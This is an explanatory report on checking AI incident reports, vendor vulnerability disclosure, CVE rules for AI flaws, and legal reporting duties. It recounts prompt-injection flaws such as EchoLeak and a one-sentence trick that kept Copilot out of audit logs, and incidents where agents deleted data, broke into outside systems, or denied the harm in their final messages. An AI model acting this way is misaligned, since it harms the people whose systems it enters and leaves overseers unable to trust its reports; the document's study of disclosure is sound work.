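*When Your AI Becomes a Target* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2024) combines earlier reports with newly collected incidents, for a total of 32, to try to go beyond the public record. Bieringer and colleagues, three of whom also worked on that collection, list its source as anonymous reports, so the new incidents presumably came from practitioners who knew the affected systems but did not want to be named.

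Many of the incidents happened because somebody had not followed good security or privacy practice. Practitioners may see more of these ordinary failures than the research literature on attacks suggests. But according to Bieringer and colleagues, the 32 incidents include conventional security incidents and problems unrelated to security, as well as attacks on models.

The collection shows that people in industry know of incidents that have not reached the public. It cannot show how many, because nobody knows how many people had something to report and kept silent. Grosse and colleagues complain that published incidents leave out crucial information about the company and its AI application, which makes it impossible to study the attackers' motives properly. Anonymous reports have a similar problem, because they have to leave out some of the same information to protect the people who made them.

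MITRE's sharing service is a more permanent attempt to collect such incidents. MITRE (2024) announced it after working with more than 15 companies, including Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and CrowdStrike. Anyone can submit an attack or an accident through a public form, and MITRE then considers the submitter's organisation for membership in a trusted group that receives anonymised data. This gives companies a reason to contribute, because they may learn about attacks on others. Colter and colleagues want the reports to cover the affected system and its users, the attacker, and how the incident was detected. They based the form on STIX, a standard for exchanging threat information, so that it fits in with other cybersecurity reports.

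This may help members defend themselves, but it adds little to the public record because researchers outside the group cannot read the reports. Even a member may be unable to trace an anonymised case back to its source. The case can be checked only if the victim or MITRE later publishes more about it.

### Checking a report step by step

The first step is to trace the story to the most detailed first-hand source. News articles usually link to or name the place where they found the story, and a checker follows these references until they stop. Wang and colleagues rank the possible sources by the strength of their evidence:

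1. an account of the incident by the company involved, known as a postmortem
2. a confirmation by the vendor
3. a CVE entry or security advisory
4. a disclosure by the researcher who found the problem
5. an account by the victim
6. news coverage alone

This order makes sense for learning how an event happened, since the company involved usually has the most technical detail. It works less well for assessing harm, because a vendor has a reason to play it down and the victim's account can be the better source. The checker should also save a dated copy of each page, since publishers revise their stories.

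The second step is to compare the date, product, numbers and cause in the story with those in the source. Dates are often wrong because a writer may confuse when an event happened, when somebody noticed it and when somebody published it. Product names can be wrong because a writer may name the company or the model when only one product was affected.

Reports of the same incident can give different figures without any obvious mistake. In February 2026 an AI agent with a cryptocurrency wallet accidentally sent a large number of tokens to a stranger. No attacker was involved. Wang and colleagues cite two headlines about the incident, one giving the tokens' value as $250,000 and the other as $442,000. The price of such tokens changes quickly, and selling many at once can lower it, so both figures may have been right at some moment.

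Two sources can also attach different meanings to the same number. In the Chinese tax case, MITRE reports losses of over $77 million, while Tuovinen and Halunen write that the criminals acquired $77 million through fraudulent invoices. The face value of the false invoices, the criminals' profit and the tax the state failed to collect could be very different sums. A checker would need the court or police record to know which one the figure refers to.

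Disagreements about the cause are harder to settle. According to press reports, Amazon's coding agent Kiro caused an outage by deleting and recreating a computing environment. Amazon blamed misconfigured access controls. Both explanations could be true, because an agent can delete only what its permissions allow. The checker should record each party's explanation separately.

The third step is to look for confirmation by a second party with its own access to the facts. Ten articles that rely on the same anonymous source count as one source. When Replit's coding agent deleted a customer's database, the customer reported it and Replit's chief executive confirmed it. The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents is better supported because Hugging Face and OpenAI both published reports, and METR read the agents' messages and transcripts. Neither event had an outside attacker. An attack on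 an AI system can be harder to confirm because the victim may not notice it. For example, an attack through the EchoLeak flaw would have given the victim no visible sign, though nobody is known to have exploited the flaw outside a test.

An agent's own explanation does not count as a second party, although journalists often quote it. When Wang and colleagues rebuilt incidents to test them, agents running on Gemini 3.5 Flash left the harm out of their final message or denied it in 77 of 136 harmful sessions.

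The last step is to record what remains unknown. If a field is left empty, a later reader cannot tell whether the checker looked for the fact and failed to find it, or never looked. "Unknown", "disputed" and "not checked" should be separate entries. Some of Tuovinen and Halunen's eight possible incidents, for example, were uncertain only because the database linked to an article behind a paywall. Somebody with a subscription could settle those cases in minutes if the checker has recorded that the paywall was the problem.

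### The ROGUE-AI source check

Wang and colleagues checked all 253 of their incidents this way and published the results in November 2026. The incidents had first come to light between January 2025 and October 2026.

| Result | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Source confirmed the record | 168 |
| Source confirmed the record after a correction | 76 |
| Source contradicted the record | 2 |
| Unconfirmed | 7 |

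Language models did most of this work. Some searched the web and wrote a record of each incident. Others, which the group calls verifiers, compared each record with the most detailed source they could find. The verifiers usually corrected a number, a date or the name of a model. A person stepped in when no model could confirm a source.

Three records in ten needed a correction. The verifiers checked records that other models had written, so an error could have come from the journalist or from the model that summarised the story. Wang and colleagues do not separate the two, so their result is a better guide to the reliability of unchecked database entries than to the reliability of the press.

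Each of the 168 confirmations means that a record agreed with its most detailed source, which could itself be wrong. The searchers and the verifiers included the same two Claude models, so both could misread a page in the same way. The group had a person check its labels, such as whether an incident had an attacker, on a random sample of 30 and found no disagreement. It lists no such human check for the comparison of records with their sources.

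After the check, 199 incidents met the group's conditions for further study, and most of them were not attacks by real adversaries. Researchers' demonstrations on products in use accounted for 89, vendors' own tests for 28, and reports about attackers' campaigns for 10. The other 72 caused harm outside any test, but 62 of those had no attacker. The correction rate therefore comes mainly from demonstrations and accidents. Researchers usually publish detailed accounts of the attacks they demonstrate, which makes those records easier to check. Records of real attacks could well contain more errors. Of the 199 incidents, 29 rested on news coverage alone.

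Language models made it practical to check hundreds of records, and a small team maintaining a database could use them in the same way. A model reading these pages may follow instructions in them, just as it may follow instructions hidden in logs, because pages about prompt injection often quote such instructions in full. Wang and colleagues told their models to treat everything on a page as data. This reduces the risk but does not eliminate it, so a model doing this work should not have access to anything valuable.

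### The Swedish television deletion

One of the two contradicted records concerned a Swedish reality show, *The Challenge Sverige*. Nobody has suggested that an attacker was involved. If the original story is right, an AI agent caused harm without one. The case is useful because the story changed within a day and not all the retellings reflected the change.

In October 2026 the newspaper Aftonbladet, citing anonymous sources, reported that the production company Mastiff had let an AI agent into its server and that the agent had deleted the finished season. The broadcaster, TV4, confirmed that the edited episodes were gone and moved the premiere from 22 November to 2027. At this stage, TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent reportedly deletes full season of Swedish TV show* carefully attributed the agent's role to Aftonbladet's sources and noted that TV4 had confirmed only a "technical breakdown".

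The Insider's Russian account, *ИИ-агент удалил смонтированный сезон шведского реалити-шоу The Challenge*, gives the clearest sequence of what followed. TV4 first said it knew nothing about an AI agent. Mastiff's chief executive declined to comment and referred questions to TV4. TV4's programme director, Mia Lindqvist, then denied that an AI agent had acted on its own and said the main problem was that Mastiff's backup had failed. At about three in the afternoon, TV4 announced that its investigation had found "the human factor" at Mastiff to blame, not AI. TV4's own news desk had at first repeated the claim about the agent, according to Observator News' *Un sezon întreg al unui reality-show, pierdut înainte de premieră*.

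Later readers could easily get the wrong impression. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* opens by stating as fact that an agent deleted the work, and gives TV4's finding only in the second paragraph. Digital Trends' *A TV show’s entire season was reportedly erased by an AI agent* reports that Lindqvist had not ruled out AI entirely, which fits her first denial better than TV4's later announcement. Infostart's *Az AI gondolt egyet, és törölt egy még be nem mutatott sorozatot* (2026), a Hungarian article, cites the news site hvg.hu, which had cited Cybernews. It too presents the deletion as the AI's decision before giving TV4's denial. It also describes the anonymous sources as employees of the production company, which the other accounts do not. This may be correct, but checking it would require reading Aftonbladet's original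 report.

Applying the four steps to these accounts gives the following record.

| Claim | Support | Entry in the record |
|---|---|---|
| The edited season was lost | Aftonbladet's sources and TV4 agree | Confirmed |
| Mastiff's backup failed | TV4 | Stated by the broadcaster |
| An AI agent had access to the server | Aftonbladet's anonymous sources | Alleged |
| The agent deleted the season | Aftonbladet's sources; TV4 denies it | Disputed |
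| A person at Mastiff made a mistake | TV4's investigation | Stated by the broadcaster, no details published |

Wang and colleagues were right not to accept the headline, but "disputed" describes the evidence better than "contradicted". TV4 did not run the server. Its first statement repeated what Mastiff had told it, and Tom's Hardware notes that TV4 has kept the details of its investigation private. "Human factor" is a broad term that could cover an employee who deleted the wrong folder or one who gave an agent too much access. TV4's statement that AI was not to blame suggests the first, but Lindqvist's earlier denial was about an agent acting on its own, which did not rule out the second. Wang and colleagues kept the Kiro outage in their study even though Amazon also denied that its agent was to blame.

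Mastiff is the party most likely to have first-hand evidence. A server log would probably settle the matter if it showed which account issued the deletion and whether a person or a program was using that account.

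## Getting technical facts from vendors

When an attack involves a commercial AI product, the vendor usually has the logs and the system prompt and knows the exact model version. Outsiders learn these facts only if the vendor publishes them or answers questions. EchoLeak became public because researchers reported it and Microsoft acknowledged it, but vendors do not acknowledge every report.

### How a vendor handles a report

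A researcher who finds that a company's AI assistant follows instructions hidden in calendar invitations first needs somewhere to report it. Some vendors run a bug bounty programme, which pays for valid reports. Others run a vulnerability disclosure programme, which accepts reports and sets rules for testing but pays nothing. Some only publish an email address.

The vendor's staff then decide whether the report is in scope, meaning it concerns a product and a type of flaw that the vendor has agreed to consider. If it is, they try to reproduce the flaw, rate its severity and fix it. The researcher usually keeps the flaw secret until an agreed date so that attackers do not learn of it before the fix is ready. Lastly, the vendor decides whether to give the flaw a CVE and what else to publish.

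The public may learn nothing about a flaw if the vendor has no channel for reporting it, rules the report out of scope, or fixes the flaw without telling anyone. The researcher can still publish alone, but readers then have only the researcher's account.

A victim who reports a break-in needs to know what the intruder did in the victim's account, and when. Bounty programmes deal with weaknesses instead, and a CVE describes a weakness without listing who exploited it. The CVE rules do not entitle the victim to the vendor's logs, which is one reason participants in NIST's workshop wanted customers to negotiate audit rights in advance.

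### Which vendors accept reports about AI

Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, studied the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors. They took the companies from product lists by Gartner, a market research firm, and left out those that had only added a chatbot to their website. They searched for each vendor's policy using bug bounty platforms, search engines and the vendor's own site. They found no reporting channel for 96 vendors, or 36%. Another 40% ran a bounty programme, 16% ran an unpaid programme, and 8% gave only a contact address.

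Only 48 vendors (18%) mentioned AI flaws in their policies. Piao and colleagues collected every passage about AI from these policies and counted how often a policy placed each type of flaw in or out of scope. These are some of their counts.

| Type of flaw | Mentions that put it in scope | All mentions | Share in scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 9 | 100% |
| Model extraction | 9 | 10 | 90% |
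| Data poisoning | 6 | 7 | 86% |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 14 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 22 | 45% |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 11 | 27% |
| Hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) | 1 | 7 | 14% |

These percentages are based on small numbers of mentions. The 71% for prompt injection means 10 of 14 mentions within the 48 policies, so at most 10 of the 264 vendors, or about 4%, explicitly accepted reports of prompt injection. Only three explicitly accepted reports of jailbreaks, and one vendor changing its position would move the jailbreak percentage by nine percentage points.

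A vendor whose policy does not mention AI may still accept reports of attacks on its AI systems. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, has no AI rules in its policy but has fixed a flaw that let an attacker run code through a prompt injection. A few vendors refuse such reports outright. Tripadvisor, for example, excludes all attacks on its AI systems.

Vendors have reasons for treating these flaws differently. Model extraction threatens their intellectual property, so nearly all vendors that mention it want reports of it. Google excludes jailbreaks, arguing that they affect only the user's own session and may be impossible to prevent completely. OpenAI argues that problems in a model's behaviour are not separate flaws it can fix directly. It and seven other vendors take reports of such problems through another channel, such as an online form, and do not pay for them. Anthropic, by contrast,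 has focused a bounty programme on universal jailbreaks, which work on many different requests.

Google's and OpenAI's reasons make sense for programmes that pay for bugs engineers can repair. But they mean that someone can report a working jailbreak to the vendor without producing any public record, so a database built from vendors' notices will contain few jailbreaks, however often attackers use them.

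Reports can also go to the wrong company. Many applications run on another company's model, and the researcher may not know whose. Piao and colleagues want application vendors to forward reports to the model's developer or to name the AI services they depend on.

The figures date from August 2025, and policies were changing quickly. At least 20 vendors revised their rules on AI in 2024, and more than 15 did so in the first eight months of 2025. Anyone investigating an older incident should look for an archived copy of the policy that applied at the time.

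### Legal protection for researchers

Testing someone else's system can break computer misuse laws even if the tester means no harm. Some vendors therefore offer a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow the vendor's rules. Piao and colleagues found such a clause in 67% of the policies that mention AI and in 18% of the others. About 54 of the 264 vendors, or one in five, offer a safe harbour when those with no policy are counted.

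The promise binds only the vendor that makes it. A test of an AI agent may reach another company's website or a model rented from a third party, and neither owner has promised anything. The rules can also be hard to interpret. Most policies with a section on legal compliance ask researchers to obey "all applicable laws" without naming any. One policy forbids any action that could harm the vendor's language models, and a researcher planning a prompt injection cannot be sure whether the rule forbids the test.

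A careful researcher tests a flaw using only their own accounts and invented data. This protects other people, but the test cannot show whether a criminal has already used the flaw on a real customer.

### When a flaw in a hosted service gets a CVE

More than 530 organisations, called CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs), can assign CVEs, according to Cybersecurity Dive's *CVE Program eyes automation and globalization to weather AI ‘vulnpocalypse’* (2026). Many are vendors that assign CVEs to flaws in their own products. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since 25 August 2026, normally give the vendor the first chance to assign one.

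Customers who install software on their own machines have to update it themselves, so they need to hear about flaws. A vendor can fix a hosted service for everyone at once because it runs on the vendor's servers. Microsoft's *Anatomy of a cloud service security update* (2022) explains that from 2019 the rules allowed a CVE for a cloud flaw only if customers or others had to act.

The CVE Program has since dropped that condition. A CNA must not refuse a CVE solely because the product is a cloud service or uses AI. It should publish the flaw and assign a CVE if the flaw could cause significant harm, or if anyone other than the vendor needs to act or assess the risk. CVE entries that cover only hosted products carry a special tag.

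These rules use "must" for obligations and "should" for recommendations, so vendors keep considerable discretion. Microsoft announced in *Toward greater transparency* (2024) that it would publish CVEs for its cloud services. The promise, as quoted in TechBriefly's *Microsoft confirms critical cloud vulnerabilities no action needed* (2025), covers "critical" flaws. Microsoft has kept it in at least some cases. The Stack's *Microsoft pushes patches for a trio of critical Azure vulnerabilities* describes three CVEs for flaws in Microsoft's Azure cloud platform that required no action from customers. "Critical" is Microsoft's highest severity rating, above "important", so the promise can still leave out serious flaws. MITRE calls this kind of threshold a "bug bar".

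If a flaw is already public and the vendor refuses to assign a CVE or does not answer within 72 hours, the organisation that supervises the vendor's CVE work must decide whether the flaw is real. If it is, that organisation must have another CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) assign a CVE within a further 72 hours. If the flaw is not yet public and the vendor accepts that it exists but will not assign a CVE, a researcher can ask a "CNA of last resort", such as MITRE. Since August 2026, a vendor loses its first claim to assign the CVE if it accepts CVE requests only on terms that restrict publication.

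Outside help may be slow, however. CISA's vulnerability response team was handling between 360 and 400 cases at a time in August 2026, Cybersecurity Dive reports. CISA wants AI companies to play a bigger part in the CVE programme, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026). If more of them become CNAs, they may assign CVEs faster, but each will also be the first to decide whether its own flaws get CVEs.

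### When a flaw in a model's behaviour gets a CVE

The CVE Program defines a vulnerability as a weakness in a product that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. A prompt injection that makes a mail assistant send out a contract fits this definition, but a jailbreak that makes a chatbot write an insult probably does not, because nobody gains access to anything.

Many cases lie between these two. Under the rules, CNAs should not count bypassing an "inherently imperfect" detection or protection technique as a vulnerability, unless the technique is fundamentally ineffective or contains a specific flaw. A vendor could argue that a model's trained refusals are such a technique, but others could dispute this because the rule does not mention AI. A CNA that cannot reach a clear decision after a good-faith effort should assign the CVE.

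NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues that models should almost never receive CVEs. Anyone with unrestricted access to a model can try to extract it or feed it adversarial inputs, so these weaknesses are common to machine learning and a CVE would not identify anything to fix. NVIDIA would assign CVEs to the software around the model, such as an application that lets strangers send unlimited queries. A CVE programme working group drafting guidance on AI flaws similarly emphasised that most issues arise in applications rather than in models, according to the minutes of the CVE Board (2025).

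This approach works well for cases like EchoLeak, where the CVE names Copilot and the vendor could fix the product, but less well when several products share a vulnerable model. Some weaknesses belong to a particular version of a model, and without a common identifier, reports about three products built on that version may look like three unrelated flaws. NVIDIA also develops AI models, so it has an interest in the answer.

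A flaw's CVE entry may contain very little. Two flaws in Microsoft 365 Copilot's chat feature entered the CVE list in August 2025, and the Spanish cybersecurity institute INCIBE reproduces their entries in *CVE-2025-53787* (2025) and *CVE-2025-53774* (2025). Both have the same one-line description, "Microsoft 365 Copilot BizChat Information Disclosure Vulnerability", and the same type, command injection. They differ only in their identifiers and severity scores, 8.2 and 6.5. A reader cannot learn from either entry what information the flaw exposed or how an attacker would have obtained it.

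A CVE is still useful because it shows that a CNA accepts that the flaw existed, but finding the relevant entries takes work. Maugeri (2025), in *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, built a system of several AI agents to sort CVEs into flaws unrelated to AI, flaws in the AI supply chain, and attacks on AI itself.

### The gap in Copilot's audit log

A vendor may decide not to issue a CVE for a flaw it fixes, as Microsoft did in August 2025 with a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Companies use an audit log to see who opened which file. When an employee asks Copilot to summarise a file, the log should show that Copilot opened it on the employee's behalf. On 4 July 2025 Korman, a researcher at Pistachio, found that Copilot sometimes left no entry. Pistachio sells security training and was developing a product that relied on the log. Korman describes the flaw in Pistachio's *Copilot Broke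 Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*.

A user could create the gap with one sentence asking Copilot not to include a link to the file. Copilot then gave the summary, and the log stayed empty. An employee about to join a competitor could have read confidential files this way without leaving a trace. The gap could also occur by accident, which is how Korman noticed it. He demonstrated a vulnerability, but nobody has shown that an attacker used it, and the flaw would have removed the evidence of such use.

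Korman reported the problem to Microsoft at once. On 10 July he found that Copilot's behaviour had changed, although Microsoft's case page still listed staff as trying to reproduce the problem. On 2 August Microsoft told him that the full fix would arrive on 17 August and that he could publish from the 18th.

When Korman asked about a CVE, Microsoft replied that it assigns one only when customers need to take action. He pointed out that this contradicted Microsoft's 2024 policy. Microsoft then gave a different reason, that it had rated the flaw "important" and not "critical". On 14 August it told him it had no plans to inform customers.

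Korman accepts that the second reason fits Microsoft's policy, but argues that the policy conflicts with the CVE rules, which recommend a CVE whenever someone other than the vendor needs to assess the risk. He seems right, because a company with an incomplete log has to decide whether it can still rely on that log, and Microsoft cannot decide that for it. But the rule is only a recommendation, so Microsoft did not break an obligation.

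Most public accounts of the case come from Korman's post. The AI Incident Database keeps a copy of the post. OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Flaw Enables Undetectable Access to Sensitive Files* (2025) is an AI-generated summary of the same events. Petri's *Microsoft Fixes Critical Copilot Flaw Allowing Audit Log Evasion* quotes the post and calls the flaw "critical" in its headline, although Microsoft refused to issue a CVE on the grounds that the flaw was not critical.

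Part of the story has separate support. According to heise online's *AI assistant* (2025), Michael Bargury of Zenity had shown at the Black Hat security conference in August 2024 that there were errors in how Microsoft logs AI access to files. Microsoft therefore had about a year's public warning before the fix.

### What is lost when nobody announces a fix

Fixing the service did not restore the missing log entries. An investigator who sees no Copilot access to a file in a log from July 2025 may conclude that nobody read the file through Copilot, but the log can't show whether anyone did, because the entry could be missing. To know which logs may be incomplete, the investigator needs the dates on which the flaw began and ended. Korman's post gives the end date, but only Microsoft could say when the flaw began.

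This matters most to companies that have to prove who saw what. Korman gives the example of firms that may rely on the log to comply with HIPAA, the US health privacy law. Courts also use audit logs as evidence.

An unannounced fix also leaves a gap in the public record. This Copilot flaw is not on the CVE list, and the public would have no account of it if Korman had kept quiet. The practice is older than AI assistants. TechTarget describes an earlier case in which Microsoft fixed a flaw in a cloud service without even telling Tenable, the security company that had reported it.

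Vendors can reply that they change hosted services constantly and that customers would soon ignore notices if they received one for every repair. That argument is fair when a fix ends the problem, but much weaker when the flaw has damaged something the customer keeps, such as a log, or when an attacker may have copied data before the fix.

Public notice also allows other people to check whether a fix works. In a related case, Katie Knowles of Datadog, which sells monitoring software, tested a Microsoft tool that companies use to build their own agents (*Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio*, 2026). In August 2025 she found that the tool did not log several administrative actions that it should have logged according to Microsoft's documentation. Someone with permission to edit an agent could have removed its login requirement, turned off conversation recording and published the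 new version. They could then have extracted the agent's data anonymously, and the owner's security team would have had no record of it.

Microsoft confirmed the problem and rated it "important". In October Datadog found that four types of action now appeared in the log, but in November two of them were missing again. Microsoft worked on another fix, but in January one type still appeared only some of the time. In March 2026 Microsoft told Knowles that its engineers could not reproduce the fault.

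Neither side could settle the disagreement, but customers can repeat Knowles's test on their own agents because she published the steps. She also listed other records of who was using the tool while the entries were missing.

### What companies reveal when an agent goes wrong

Companies also publish reports about agents that went wrong without an attacker. Manifold Security, which sells security for AI agents, keeps a public ledger of incidents in which agents took harmful actions that their operators did not intend, excluding deliberate attacks. By 30 October 2026, the ledger listed 59 incidents from July 2025 to September 2026. *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* (IT Brew, 2026) reports Manifold's main findings.

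Companies took a median of 70 days to disclose an incident. Only about seven incidents (12%) came with the exact model and version, and about 14 (24%) with the full root cause. Companies did not fully reveal 92% of the "core details" of the agents' setup, which also include the system prompt and reasoning settings.

The 70 days run from the agent's first action, so they include time when the company may not have known that anything had happened. For example, on 9 October 2026 Anthropic disclosed the false tip that its model had sent to police in Philadelphia 83 days earlier. The tip went undetected for the first 72 of those days, so better monitoring would have shortened the delay far more than faster publication.

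The ledger also omits undisclosed incidents, so the typical delay could be longer than 70 days. Manifold has a commercial reason to show that companies know and reveal too little about their agents. Because the ledger excludes deliberate attacks, its percentages may not apply to reports of attacks.

Two incidents that became public in September 2026, neither involving an outside attacker, show how differently the facts can emerge. The Associated Press's *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) gives the dates of both.

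On 18 June an OpenAI agent got into a public Australian government website that publishes Medicare statistics. The site held totals for health spending and drug subsidies, and the government said the agent had not accessed any personal information. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the incident public on 24 September, after a phone call with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and said the company had taken too long. OpenAI said its models had taken actions it "did not intend".

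Google's Gemini model broke into the systems of three companies in May, during tests of its ability to carry out cyberattacks. Google confirmed this on 18 September, after The Wall Street Journal inquired about it. Google said the model had guessed passwords in one case and found passwords and other credentials in a public repository in the other two.

The public learned of the Australian incident after 98 days and of Google's after 110 to 140 days. The Australian government, which was the affected party, announced the incident there itself. The AP timeline does not give the date Google told the three companies. Google explained how its model got in, while OpenAI's quoted statement does not describe the method. Google's admission was therefore more useful to a security team, even though it came later and followed a journalist's question.

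The start-up Irregular ran the Gemini tests, and had also run tests in which models from Anthropic and Meta broke into outside systems. Meta disclosed its incident on 5 August, a few days after Anthropic, and Google's confirmation came six weeks later. When several vendors use the same contractor, an early report from one can help the others decide where to look for similar incidents.

### Reasons for withholding facts

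Some information is dangerous or unfair to publish, but a vendor can often answer the following questions without releasing an attacker's text, its own system prompt or a customer's name:

- Which product and model version did the flaw or intrusion affect?
- When did the problem begin, and when did the vendor stop it?
- What could somebody read, change or do?
- How did the vendor look for signs of exploitation, and how far back do its logs go?
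- How many customers did it affect, and has the vendor told them?

A vendor may worry that publication will help copycats. This is a good reason to wait for a fix, since attackers can learn where to search from even a vague notice. Once the vendor has fixed a hosted service, the attack should no longer work there, though it may still work on a competitor's product. The vendor can then withhold its exact wording and still answer all five questions. The CVE Program requires each entry to name at least one product and give the type or cause of the flaw, neither of which amounts to working instructions. The vendor can share more sensitive details privately. Anthropic has done this with indicators of compromise, which are technical traces, such as addresses or file hashes, that help others recognise the same intruder. Keeping the gap in Copilot's log secret after the fix protected very little,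 because Bargury had already discussed it on stage.

Vendors also delay because they have not finished investigating. Hal Lonas, the chief technology officer of the identity-checking company Trulioo, told IT Brew that 70 days was far too long, but he also described disclosure as a balance between being responsible and having the facts in order. Early statements can be wrong, as TV4's changing explanations of its lost season showed. But a vendor can tell the affected party that something has happened before it knows why. Hugging Face reported that it suspected an AI agent of breaking into its systems before OpenAI identified the agent as its own. OpenAI could have told Australia that an agent had entered the Medicare site, and on what date, without knowing what led the agent there. Jack Nelson, the security chief of the software company Ivanti, would often tell a product's users before telling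 the public. A first notice should carry a date and list what is still unknown, so that nobody mistakes it for the final account.

Vendors' fear of liability is harder to address. A customer may use a vendor's statement in a lawsuit, and a notice about missing log entries could lead hundreds of customers to demand compensation. Lawyers will reasonably want to check the wording, but they can remove speculation about fault and still leave in the dates and the records affected. Customers may have legal duties they cannot meet without these facts. Some laws now require vendors to report serious incidents within a fixed time, which limits how long a company can stay silent.

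Trade secrets justify withholding some of the technical record. A system prompt may contain months of work, and Google describes a model's architecture and weights as sensitive intellectual property. A vendor could show such material to an independent investigator who publishes only the conclusions. The name and version of a model that customers already use are much harder to defend as secrets, yet companies gave them in only about seven of Manifold's 59 incidents. For an unreleased model, the vendor can use the same label, such as "internal model A", in every report. Readers could then see whether one model was responsible for several incidents without learning anything about how it works.

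## Using the reports that laws require

A vendor that would rather keep an incident quiet may still have to report it to a public authority. The legal deadlines are measured in days, while companies took a median of 70 days to disclose the agent incidents in Manifold's ledger. But most of these laws apply only after serious harm, and most of the reports go to officials who keep them confidential. Anyone building a public record needs to know which events the laws cover and which reports outsiders can read.

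### The main laws

The EU's AI Act contains two of the most relevant reporting duties. It calls a vendor a "provider" and an operator a "deployer". Article 73 covers high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Article 55 covers general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning the most capable models that can serve many purposes. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act cover frontier models, which developers train with very large amounts of computing power. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates companies with publicly traded shares, has a rule on cybersecurity incidents, whether or not they involve AI.

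| Law | Who must report | What triggers the duty | Deadline | Recipient | Can the public read the report? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | Vendors of high-risk systems | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of duties that protect fundamental rights | 2, 10 or 15 days | National authority or the EU's AI Office | No |
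| AI Act, Article 55, with its code of practice | Vendors of general-purpose models with systemic risk | The same harms, and serious cybersecurity breaches | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | AI Office | No |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services | No, only anonymised annual summaries from 2027 |
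| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large developers of frontier models | Similar to California's | 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The office issues annual reports |
| SEC rule, Form 8-K, Item 1.05 | US-listed companies | A cybersecurity incident that the company judges material | Four business days after that judgement | SEC | Yes |

Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, sets out Article 73 in full. A vendor normally has 15 days to report a serious incident after learning of it, but 10 if somebody has died and two if the incident has disrupted critical infrastructure. It can send an incomplete report first and complete it later. The vendor must also investigate the incident. It must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later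 study of the causes, which could preserve evidence that a quick repair would destroy.

The deadlines for general-purpose models come from a code of practice, which vendors can sign to show that they comply with the Act. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists deadlines of two days for disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm. The vendor then sends an update every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

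National authorities receive reports on most high-risk systems. The European Commission's AI Office generally receives them when one company made both the system and the general-purpose model inside it. For medical devices, Article 73 covers only breaches of duties to protect fundamental rights, so a researcher studying injuries needs the reports filed under medical device law.

### What the EU postponed in 2026

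The high-risk rules that the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed will apply from December 2027 to systems in sensitive areas such as recruitment, and from August 2028 to AI in regulated products. The regulation did not postpone Article 73, which applies from 2 August 2026 according to both artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* and Pustozerova and colleagues.

Even so, the duty may have little effect before December 2027. The postponed part of the Act includes the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, so a vendor could argue that none of its products counts as high-risk yet. A regulator could answer that legislators would have postponed Article 73 too if they had wanted to delay it.

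The Act will apply to most high-risk systems on the market before the new date only if their design changes significantly after it. A company that sold a recruitment tool in 2026 and never significantly changed its design might therefore never have to report an incident under Article 73. Vendors of systems intended for public authorities have until August 2030 to comply.

The guidance on Article 73 is also late. The Act required the European Commission to publish it by August 2025, but the Commission was still consulting on a draft and a reporting template that November.

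Article 55 does not depend on the high-risk rules, and the EU did not postpone it. The first European reports of attacks will therefore probably concern general-purpose models.

### Thresholds in the United States

California's law has applied since January 2026, but it defines a critical safety incident narrowly. The theft of a frontier model's weights, or a developer's loss of control of a model, counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. The definition also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls counts if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and did not happen in a test designed to produce it.

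New York's law covers similar events but gives developers less time to report them. New York amended the law before it took effect, so summaries of the version legislators passed in 2025 can be wrong about the amended law.

Under the SEC's test, information is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important (Chincholikar and Chawla, 2026, *The AI incident disclosure shadow*). A theft that is material for a small company could therefore be immaterial for a very large one. A company must decide without unreasonable delay whether an incident is material, but the four days begin only after it has decided.

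Buie-Moltz's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance* describes two House bills, introduced on 23 July 2026, that would create wider duties. The FRONTIER Act would require developers of advanced AI to report incidents and undergo independent audits. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers of certain powerful systems to be able to shut them down, and would let federal officials intervene in an emergency.

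### Three events under these laws

The following table applies the laws to three invented events: a vulnerability, an attack on an AI system, and harm caused by an agent without an outside attacker.

| Event | Article 73 | Article 55 and the code | California and New York | SEC rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers find a serious flaw in an office assistant, with no known victim | No | Probably not | No | No |
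| A criminal uses prompt injection to steal one firm's data through the assistant | No, unless the assistant is part of a high-risk system | Possibly, as a serious cybersecurity breach | No, unless the theft leads to catastrophic harm | Yes, if the firm is listed and judges the theft material |
| A developer's agent breaks into another company during a test | Probably not | Possibly, if the model is already on the EU market | Only if the agent deceived its developer and showed a materially greater catastrophic risk | Yes, if the company it broke into is listed and judges the intrusion material |

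EchoLeak resembles the first event. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that Article 73 applies only when harm occurs, so it does not cover a compromised system or an agent vulnerability unless such harm results. None of these laws would reliably produce a record of a flaw like EchoLeak, so the public would still depend on the vendor or the researchers to announce it.

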